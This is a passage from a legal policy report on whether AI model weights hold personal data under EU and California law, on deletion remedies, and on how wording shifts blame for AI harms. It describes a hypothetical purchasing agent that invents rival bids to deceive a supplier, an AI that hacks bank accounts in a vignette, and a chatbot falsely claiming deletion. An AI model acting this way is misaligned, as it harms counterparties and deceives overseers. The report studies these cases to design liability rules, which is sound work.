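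On this view, the piano teacher can demand access, correction or erasure for the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. Developers must still obey the GDPR during training, but a breach doesn't make it unlawful for a company to use the model later. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The first two steps would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no names. A text file stores a name as a series of numbers, each of which stands for a letter found in thousands of other words. No single number refers to Mia Müller, but the file contains her name because a computer can put the letters back together. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information anticipated a version of this objection and replied that an encrypted file has a key that restores the whole text, while no key restores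 a model's whole training set. That is true, but it doesn't settle the piano teacher's question, which is about one date.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) published a more careful account two days after the Hamburg paper. In the firm's view, the only personal data in a model are the few pieces it memorised because they appeared often in training. These are pseudonymised, so nobody can link them to a person without additional information, which the prompt supplies. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the right prompt depends on the application.

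Hamburg's fifth step is weak for famous people, whose birth dates a model will usually give when asked plainly. The assumption that only someone with the training data can check an answer is also wrong, since the piano teacher knows when she was born. The step is stronger for a private person who appears once or twice in the training data. A stranger who gets that person's birth date from the chatbot cannot tell whether it is right.

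Not all German regulators have followed Hamburg. In July 2025 the federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models and stated that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### The European Data Protection Board's test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked it whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model does not always fall outside the definition.

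The Board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though the numbers look nothing like the original text. Some models always involve personal data, such as one that a developer has tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Regulators must decide case by case whether other models are anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

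Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

This is a functional test because it depends on what people can get out of the model, not on where in the weights a date might be. But the Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so two regulators could disagree about whether a rate of 3 in 1,000 qualifies.

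The Board lists evidence that regulators may consider:

- how the developer chose its sources, and whether it avoided or filtered out personal data
- whether the training method limits memorisation, for example through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result
- measures that stop the finished model from outputting personal data
- audits and code reviews
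- tests against known attacks, including attempts to make the model repeat training data or to work out whether a particular record was in the training set
- documents that record the risk assessments, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who ran which tests with what results

No item on the list is decisive. The Board notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without making it harder to extract from the weights. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the testers tried.

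The list also affects who has to prove what. In Munich, GEMA had to produce matching songs before the court would find that the weights contained them. Under the Board's approach, the company has to show that its model is anonymous, so the piano teacher could complain with only a few screenshots. If the regulator finds the company's documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

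Whether a model holds personal data also matters when its developer trained it unlawfully. If it does, another company should check, before deploying the model, where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the violation in training does not make that use unlawful. Hamburg would treat every language model as anonymous, while the Board would do so only for models shown to be anonymous.

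The opinion does not bind courts. A national regulator that departs from it risks a binding decision from the Board.

### Personal data for whom?

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the same information can be personal data for one party and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte. Several people who had commented complained that nobody had told them about the transfer.

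Pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying who wrote the comments, they may not be personal data for that recipient. Chiara's case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025), draws the same conclusion. The Court applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in identical terms, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

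A company that runs someone else's model might argue that it is in Deloitte's position because it never had the training data. That argument should fail in the piano teacher's case. Deloitte lacked the list that connected codes to names, but anyone who knows the teacher's name can type it into a prompt. The argument is stronger where a model has memorised a patient's story without the name, because most companies that use the model could not recognise the patient, even though the clinic that wrote the story could.

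The judgment helps developers less with their own duties. The Court held that the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the data, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them later. By the same reasoning, a developer that collects web pages full of names can't avoid its duty to inform by arguing that its customers will receive only the model's weights.

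The Court did not deal with AI models and has yet to decide whether weights are personal data. National courts have mostly dealt with training. In an interim ruling in May 2025, the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but it did not decide whether the finished model held them. The Munich court's finding that weights can contain song lyrics supports the factual part of the piano teacher's case, although it was a copyright ruling.

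### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One clause would apply when a company finds especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, in its training sets "or in the AI system or AI model" (quoted by the Council of European Dentists, CED 2026). The company would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop it from being used in outputs or reaching third parties.

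Such a clause conflicts with Hamburg's theory, because it would require companies to remove something that, under the theory, a model cannot hold. Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation, which refers to sensitive data "memorised in the AI system or AI model". The Commission evidently accepts that a model's weights can store such data.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. National governments announced their own position on 21 October in a press release, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they kept the existing definition. A Council working paper proposed a different change, moving the phrase "means reasonably likely to be used"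 from the GDPR's introductory recitals into a binding article. The EDPB would also have to issue an opinion on anonymisation and pseudonymisation.

The governments' text would let companies process personal data without consent when they develop or operate an AI model, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that a draft from May had deleted this provision, so the governments changed their minds. Many providers already rely on legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), but its use for AI training has been legally disputed.

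The privacy campaign group noyb calls the provision a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make AI companies' interests prevail almost automatically. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the Commission's version among the proposal's gains because it would remove legal uncertainty. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the legal basis would still be Article 6 of the GDPR, with a right to object. Article 6 requires companies to weigh their interest against the individual's, so noyb's reading is the most pessimistic one available.

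If this provision becomes law, whether weights hold personal data would matter less, because a company could admit that they do and still have a legal basis for keeping the model. The piano teacher would then rely on her right to object. The European Law Institute's *Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* also seeks legal certainty about how a model's output relates to the model. None of this is law yet, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027.

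### California's AB 1008

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, settled the question by defining personal information as something that can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Bloomberg Tax she found it "fascinating" that anyone would deny that AI models store private data (*Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*).

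Under this wording, the piano teacher doesn't have to argue about fragments and relationships. It is also much easier to meet than the EDPB's test, since a system can be "capable" of an output that it produces once in a million queries. Read literally, the wording covers a model that has memorised nothing about her, because any program that can write dates is capable of writing hers. It even covers an "AI system" that finds the date through a web search. A court would probably have to require more than a coincidence, and it would then need the same evidence as a European regulator.

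California's definition of personal information covers more than people have a right to delete. The state's privacy act excludes lawfully public records from the definition, and it lets people request deletion only of information that a business collected *from* them. If the developer copied the birth date from a music school's website, the piano teacher may have no right to have it deleted, even though the model counts as holding it.

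### Three right answers and forty wrong ones

Before applying any of these tests to the birth date, the expert has to rule out chance. If the model picked dates at random from a 40-year range, with each of the roughly 14,600 dates equally likely, the chance of 3 or more correct answers in 43 would be about one in 250 million. Even if it always gave the right year and picked only the day and month at random, the chance would be about one in 4,000.

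However, models do not produce all dates equally often, and may favour some, such as 1 January. The expert should ask the model the same question about invented people with similar names. If the piano teacher's date comes up just as often for them, the model is producing a date it generally favours, not one it has retained about the teacher. If the date almost never comes up for them, the model has very probably retained it. The 0.1 per cent threshold for book passages should not be used here, because a date is only a few tokens long and a model can easily produce the correct one by chance.

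Whether the 40 wrong answers match each other also matters. If they are 40 different dates, the correct date is the most common answer, although it makes up only 3 of the 43. A stranger can pick it out by asking the question 1,000 times, probably for a few dollars at most. If the wrong answers are all the same date, the stranger will pick that one instead, and the model may have memorised an error on a website or the birthday of someone with the same name.

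| Approach | Do the weights hold her birth date? | What she can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | No | Access, correction or erasure for inputs and answers |
| EDPB | Probably, if cheap queries reveal it | The same rights, which may reach the model |
| *EDPS v SRB* | It depends on who can identify her, and here anyone with her name can | As under the EDPB's approach |
| AB 1008 | Yes, unless the date is lawfully public | Correction, and deletion only if the business got the date from her |

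Asking the company to correct the 40 wrong answers would make matters worse for her, even though the right to correction seems to cover them. If all 43 dates were right, strangers would get her real birth date 14 times as often. She would do better to object to the processing and ask for erasure. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, which it will struggle to find for a private person's birthday.

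For a public figure, correction may be the right remedy. In April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a well-known person. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted of murdering two of his sons, while correctly giving his home town and the number of his children.

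Holmen was never convicted of murder, so nobody could find the conviction in the training data. The weights may have contained nothing to erase except the true details that appeared alongside the false claim. Hamburg's focus on outputs works well in such cases, because the GDPR's duty of accuracy applies to a false answer whatever its source. The EDPB also recognises that people may obtain inaccurate personal data that a model inferred statistically. Whether weights store personal data matters much more for the 3 correct answers than for the 40 wrong ones.

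### Saved memories, chat logs and the preservation order

Chatbot companies also keep personal data in ordinary files, where the law is simpler. The notes that ChatGPT saves about a user, such as "has a daughter with asthma", are plainly personal data, and the company can find, correct and delete them.

A company may hold the same fact in several places. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, a note saved from it remains, and if she deletes only the note, the conversation still contains the fact. If the company has already trained a model on the conversation, the weights may also retain some of it. A rule that requires a chatbot to "forget" someone doesn't specify which of these copies the company must delete, so a drafter should list them: saved notes, conversations, backups, training sets and models. A chatbot can output "I have deleted that" whether or not anything was deleted, so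 a regulator should ask for the deletion records.

Courts can also override a promise to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted to search users' conversations for copies of its articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, but not business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise.

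OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

During those months, pressing "delete" removed a conversation from the user's screen but not from OpenAI's servers. The GDPR allows something similar, because the right to erasure does not apply to data that someone needs for legal claims. A company should therefore promise deletion "unless the law requires us to keep the data", and tell users when that happens. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the sampled conversations may not be personal data for the newspaper's experts if they cannot identify anyone. But people type names, addresses and illnesses into chatbots, so removing account details is not always enough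 to prevent identification.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What may remain | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting logs and notes | The stored text | Backups, and traces in the weights | Deletion records, searches, audits |
| Filtering outputs | Answers that reach users | Everything in the weights | Repeated queries to the product |
| Unlearning | The model's tendency to generate the data | Information that further training can bring back | Queries, plus attempts to recover the data |
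| Retraining | The influence of the excluded data | Copies in other documents, and the old model | Inspection of the training set, then queries |
| Destroying the model | The company's copies of the weights | Training data, and copies that others downloaded | Sworn statements, server audits |

A filter is quick and cheap to add, but it can affect other people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said a tool had flagged that name by mistake. Thousands of people share such a name, and a filter that protects one of them stops the chatbot from answering questions about the others. A filter also offers no protection if people can download the model, because they can run the weights without it.

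Unlearning changes the weights themselves, usually through extra training that makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. It takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but it may hide information rather than remove it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They made a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. The facts used in retraining gave no information about the others, so any the model recovered must still have been in the weights. The model recovered 88 per cent of its earlier accuracy on information it had learned in its original training.

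A regulator should therefore not accept a few failed queries as proof of unlearning. Hidden information may be tolerable in a model that stays on the company's servers, because outsiders cannot retrain it, but retraining is a means that someone is reasonably likely to use on a downloadable model.

The most reliable way to remove a person's details and keep a working product is to retrain the model on the original data without them. But training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, so no company will do it for each request. A sensible order would require the developer to exclude the data from the next version it trains and to filter outputs until then. The Commission's proposed clause on sensitive data similarly allows developers to block outputs where removal takes disproportionate effort. But it sets no date for the eventual removal, so a company that always finds the effort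 disproportionate could keep the data indefinitely.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to destroy models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms developed with those pictures and confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

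The FTC's wording avoids the dispute about storage because it covers any model that a company *developed using* the data, whether or not the model still contains any of it. Business records are therefore enough to decide which models the company must delete. The wording also stops a company from profiting from data it should never have had. Its weakness is that it is too broad for some models. Everalbum's models depended on its customers' photographs, but a general language model is trained on trillions of tokens, and nobody would destroy one over a single birth date. The EDPB likewise expects regulators to choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate.

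For the piano teacher, an output filter now and exclusion from the next model would be proportionate. The order should also specify the test. If the company did nothing and the true rate stayed at 3 in 1,000, another 1,000 queries would still have a 5 per cent chance of not producing her birth date. If the filter doesn't work, 10,000 queries would produce about 30 correct answers on average, and the chance of getting none would be negligible.

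## Comparing the wordings: who ends up answerable

A drafter's choice between "the system generated a false statement" and "the system lied" may affect whom people blame. Psychologists have tested this by giving members of the public vignettes (short stories) about an accident or a wrong and asking who was responsible.

### Knowledge, desire and a polluting robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 Americans online and analysed the answers of 513. Each read one version of a story in which Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made many people ill, and in the others heavy rain prevented any harm. About 43 people read each of the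 12 versions.

Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. They also did not think that "had information", or "knew" in quotation marks, suited the robot better than plain "knew". The story stated that Jarvis knew, which weakens this evidence. Desire is a better test, since the story never mentioned it. Participants gave all three similar ratings, and on average they disagreed that any of them wanted to pollute the water.

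What Jarvis knew explained about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors didn't explain. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot explained about 4 per cent. The robot got somewhat less blame than the human or the company and, oddly, less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible instead of blaming the robot. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants could blame only Jarvis.

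### Agent or tool

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) varied the wording itself. About 320 people read a story based on a computer-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500. The story described the AI either as a tool used by an artist or as an artist acting on its own. The picture then either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. Participants rated everyone's responsibility and divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

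In the agent version, participants held the artist less responsible, and held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible. The published test statistics imply differences of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in these ratings and 0.5 to 0.6 in how participants divided the money, which researchers usually call small to medium. In this report's terms, the artist resembles a deployer and the technologist a provider, so agentive wording moved some of the fine from the deployer to the provider. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the agent version also described the AI as acting more independently, so the words alone may not explain the result.

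Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, compared wordings that described more similar events. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", whose cure for the common cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. On a 100-point scale of responsibility, the company averaged 72 with the agentive wording and 69 without it, while the AI averaged 50 and 49. Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agentive wording makes people hold the company less responsible. They base this on a statistical model in which the effect of the wording depends on how much experience participants had with AI, so the model's main coefficient need not describe the average participant.

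The largest of these experiments on wording found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about AI, with or without human-sounding language. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With the results for both types of AI combined, these favoured "no meaningful effect" for every question about responsibility.

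Another 97 people read articles about AI catastrophes, and their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply. Hou and colleagues take this as proof that one reading session can change people's views. But the catastrophe articles did not affect how participants ranked users and developers either, so those rankings may be hard to change. Also, Hou's experiment varied what people read before judging an incident, while Epstein's and Petersen's varied the account of the incident itself. A statute or a lawyer's opening speech is more like an account of the incident, so Hou's result does not rule out an effect in court.

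### Freedom matters more than vocabulary

The results are clearer when the machine's freedom changes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people that a user had asked an AI system to make money and that it had done so by hacking bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, where the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a similar pattern in a vignette about a legal decision. As the AI's role grew, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

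People sometimes blame the human at least as much as the machine. In the experiments reported in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants never blamed property that could act for itself more than they blamed its owners.

Technical detail can also help a human defendant. Carro and Lagnado retold the story in which the AI chose to hack the banks, but divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. A company could therefore benefit from a diagram with many components, even if every label on it is strictly mechanistic.

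### Where the machine's share goes

Because software cannot pay damages, it matters how jurors reassign the fault they would otherwise give it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among a victim, the company behind an AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

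Three participants had started with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript, and each moved the AI's 15 per cent differently.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Victim and user take more than their proportion | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

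In 73 per cent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with part of the AI's share of the blame. That figure assumes that the company should take all of that share. If it is acceptable for each remaining party's share to grow in proportion, blame "leaked" to the victim or user in 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence of unfairness, but the sums can still be large. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $2 million loss recovers $300,000 less if that share rises from 10 to 25 per cent.

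Disclaimers may add to the effect. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), some users felt that a warning about errors put the company in a "grey area", even though they thought the company controlled the chatbot.

Across the experiments, people readily blame machines, and how free the machine seems affects how much they blame the humans. The results conflict on whether vocabulary has an effect of its own. Any such effect is probably modest, and it may shift blame from one company to another rather than away from companies.

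### What vignettes cannot show about judges

None of these experiments tested how wording affects a judge. The vignettes present as fact what the parties to a lawsuit would dispute, such as whether Jarvis knew. A judge also hears both sides, considers each legal element separately, writes reasons and can be overruled on appeal, while participants read about a page, move a slider and have nothing at stake. Mock jurors are a closer match for American civil trials, but real jurors deliberate together, and Nguyen's participants decided alone.

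In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians whether a doctor had acted reasonably in following or rejecting an AI system's advice. German courts appoint medical experts from this profession. The physicians' answers broadly resembled those of about 2,500 American and German laypeople, which suggests that vignette results from laypeople can sometimes extend to professionals. But physicians are not judges, and the experiment varied the advice and the doctor's decision, not the words describing the AI.

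### Blaming the machine

A common objection to agentive wording is that it lets companies shift blame to the AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that they could evade responsibility by attributing failures to their AI "agent", much as Air Canada appeared to do with its chatbot.

Employment law best shows that an agentive verb need not shift liability away from a company. "Our buyer lied to you" presents the employee as the one who acted, yet the employer usually has to pay, because the law attributes what employees do at work to their employer. An agentive verb is dangerous only when no such rule accompanies it. California's AB 316 bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously, whatever verb the claimant uses.

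### The responsibility gap

Mechanistic wording has the opposite weakness. If a purchasing program invents 58 rival bids in a year and its owner records each as an "output error", the log reads like a list of accidents in which nobody appears to have done anything.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a real gap in responsibility. We hold people responsible for what they can control, but the maker, owner and user of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict what it will do. Matthias wrote that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does.

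*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides Matthias's readers into "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. The deflationists are right about compensation. A company, like the keeper of a wild animal, chooses to take on something unpredictable, and Ayres and Balkin's objective standards would judge it by that choice. Carro and Lagnado's participants seemed to reason similarly, judging a developer that had skipped safety tests about as harshly as one that had run them and ignored the results.

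Matthias's argument is stronger when applied to punishment. In the "hard AI crimes" that Coco discusses, compensation may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished, and nobody deserves the punishment. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. No choice of wording will fill it, and a drafter's attempt to do so will probably lead to the wrong person being punished.

Mechanistic wording can also show a pattern without referring to motive. Any judge would be interested to read that "the system generated false bids in 29 per cent of negotiations where the price was open, and in 2 per cent where it was fixed". A company has little reason to volunteer such a comparison, so the law has to require the records behind it.

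### The person nearest the accident

Even when people blame a human, they may blame the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a nearby operator absorbs blame for a system that others designed, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a customer who shouts at an airline's desk clerk about a cancelled flight.

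In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

It is better to judge operators by what they could realistically have noticed than to exempt them. Operators are sometimes at fault, and this driver had been looking at her phone. An exemption would also remove a reason to pay attention. But a purchasing manager who approves 300 deals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is not enough to check whether a rival bid exists. Bringing the designers before the court also helps. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants blamed the user less.

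### A bid that did not exist

Suppose a furniture chain buys an AI purchasing agent from a software company and instructs it to cut costs. The agent falsely tells a supplier of table legs that a rival has offered them at $8 each. The supplier lowers its price from $10 to $8 on an order of a million legs and loses $2 million. Nobody at the chain or the software company asked the agent to make a false statement.

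Under ordinary fraud law, the supplier would have to show that someone at the chain knew the statement was false or did not care. An instruction such as "cut costs" makes that very difficult. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, about 75 per cent were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were.

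A vague goal thus lets people benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. The chain's managers may have wanted honest savings or preferred not to know where the savings came from, and their instruction would read the same either way.

A legislature that wants the supplier to have a claim could write the clause in three ways.

The **mechanistic** wording is "A business that uses an automated system to negotiate must compensate a supplier for loss caused by reasonable reliance on a false statement of fact that the system generated."

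The supplier has to prove that it received the message, that the message was false, that it relied on the message, and that it lost money as a result. It has the message in its inbox, but it needs the chain's purchasing records to show that no rival bid existed. It also needs the agent's price limit, because if the chain would never have paid more than $9, the loss was only $1 million. The chain has to pay even if it was careful. It can try to recover the money from the software company, but their contract may limit the amount to a year's fees.

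The easiest way to escape the clause is to be vague. For example, saying "We have more attractive options" might have produced the same discount without stating any fact the supplier could disprove. The clause also treats a typing error in a spreadsheet the same as a long series of invented bids.

The agentive wording is, "If an AI system knowingly deceives a supplier to obtain a lower price, the business it acts for must compensate the supplier."

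This wording has the advantage of covering misleading hints as well as false statements. But the supplier must now prove what the system knew and what it was trying to achieve. The best evidence would be a log showing that the real bids were in the agent's context when it generated a false one, together with any written reasoning and repeated trials. The guaranteed-outcome test could help prove the aim, but not the knowledge. The chain will argue that software predicts text and knows nothing, and if the judge accepts this, neither company pays. AB 316 would not prevent this argument, since the supplier still has to prove every element of its claim.

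The functional wording reads: "An automated system *pursues a lower price by false statements* if it generates them more often when they could lower the price than in comparable negotiations when they could not. A business whose system does so must compensate any supplier that relied on such a statement. The provider is jointly liable if its tests revealed the pattern or reasonable tests would have."

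Suppose the chain's logs contain 200 negotiations in which the price was open and 200 in which an earlier contract had fixed it. The agent invented bids in 58 (29 per cent) of the first group and 4 (2 per cent) of the second. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The chain's best defence is that the two groups are not comparable, because nobody discusses rival bids when the price is already fixed. An expert could answer this with the guaranteed-outcome test, by rerunning the open negotiations with the lowest possible price already agreed. If the invented bids disappear, the defence fails. But the expert needs the same version of the agent, and the software company may have replaced it several times. Without such trials, a small buyer with only three negotiations on record could not show a pattern.

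Joint liability lets the supplier collect the whole $2 million from either company. If each company paid only its own share, and the software company were bankrupt and 60 per cent at fault, the supplier would recover only $800,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint liability where both the company behind an AI system and its user were careless. For certain discrimination claims, a 2026 Colorado law instead makes developers and deployers each liable only for their own share of the fault.

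| Clause | What the supplier must prove | Records needed | Who pays | Easiest escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | False statement, reliance, loss | Messages, real bids, price limit | Deployer | Use misleading hints instead of false facts |
| Agentive | The system's knowledge and aim, reliance, loss | The same, plus the agent's context, reasoning text and trials | Deployer if the proof succeeds, but probably neither | Argue that software cannot know anything |
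| Functional | A pattern of false statements, reliance, loss | The same as for the mechanistic clause, plus logs of other negotiations, the model version and the provider's tests | Deployer, and the provider if it found or should have found the pattern | Dispute the comparison, or fail to keep the records |

The mechanistic clause is the supplier's most reliable way to recover its $2 million. The functional clause is better for holding the software company liable and for distinguishing an isolated error from a pattern. The two work well together. The mechanistic clause determines whether the supplier is compensated, and the functional clause determines whether the software company pays part of the compensation and whether a regulator can add a fine. The agentive clause adds only coverage of misleading hints, which a drafter can also get by writing "false or misleading" into the mechanistic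 clause.

All of this depends on records. *AUDITA* (2026) points out that regulators already require companies to log events, and proposes what the logs must contain for anyone to trace a harm to its cause. Among other things, it proposes certificates that record what a human authorised an agent to do. In this case, a certificate would show who gave the instruction to cut costs and whether the instruction came with any limits.

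### A checklist for the drafter

1. Name the party that pays before describing what the system did. If both provider and deployer may have to pay, decide whether the claimant can collect everything from either.
2. Make compensation depend on outputs and their effects. Require knowledge or intent only of people and companies, and only for heavier penalties.
3. Cover misleading statements as well as false ones.
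4. If a pattern matters, define it by a comparison that an expert can carry out, and specify what makes two situations comparable.
5. List the records each party must keep, including the model version and instructions, and for how long. Let the court presume the missing fact against a party that fails to keep them.
6. Tell jurors from the start that the system cannot bear a share of fault, and that its conduct counts as the conduct of the party that has to pay.
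7. Protect employees who merely approved a result, unless they knew it was wrong or had the time and information to notice.
8. Try the draft on a case in which nobody at either company knew anything. If the injured person gets nothing, be sure that this is the intended result.
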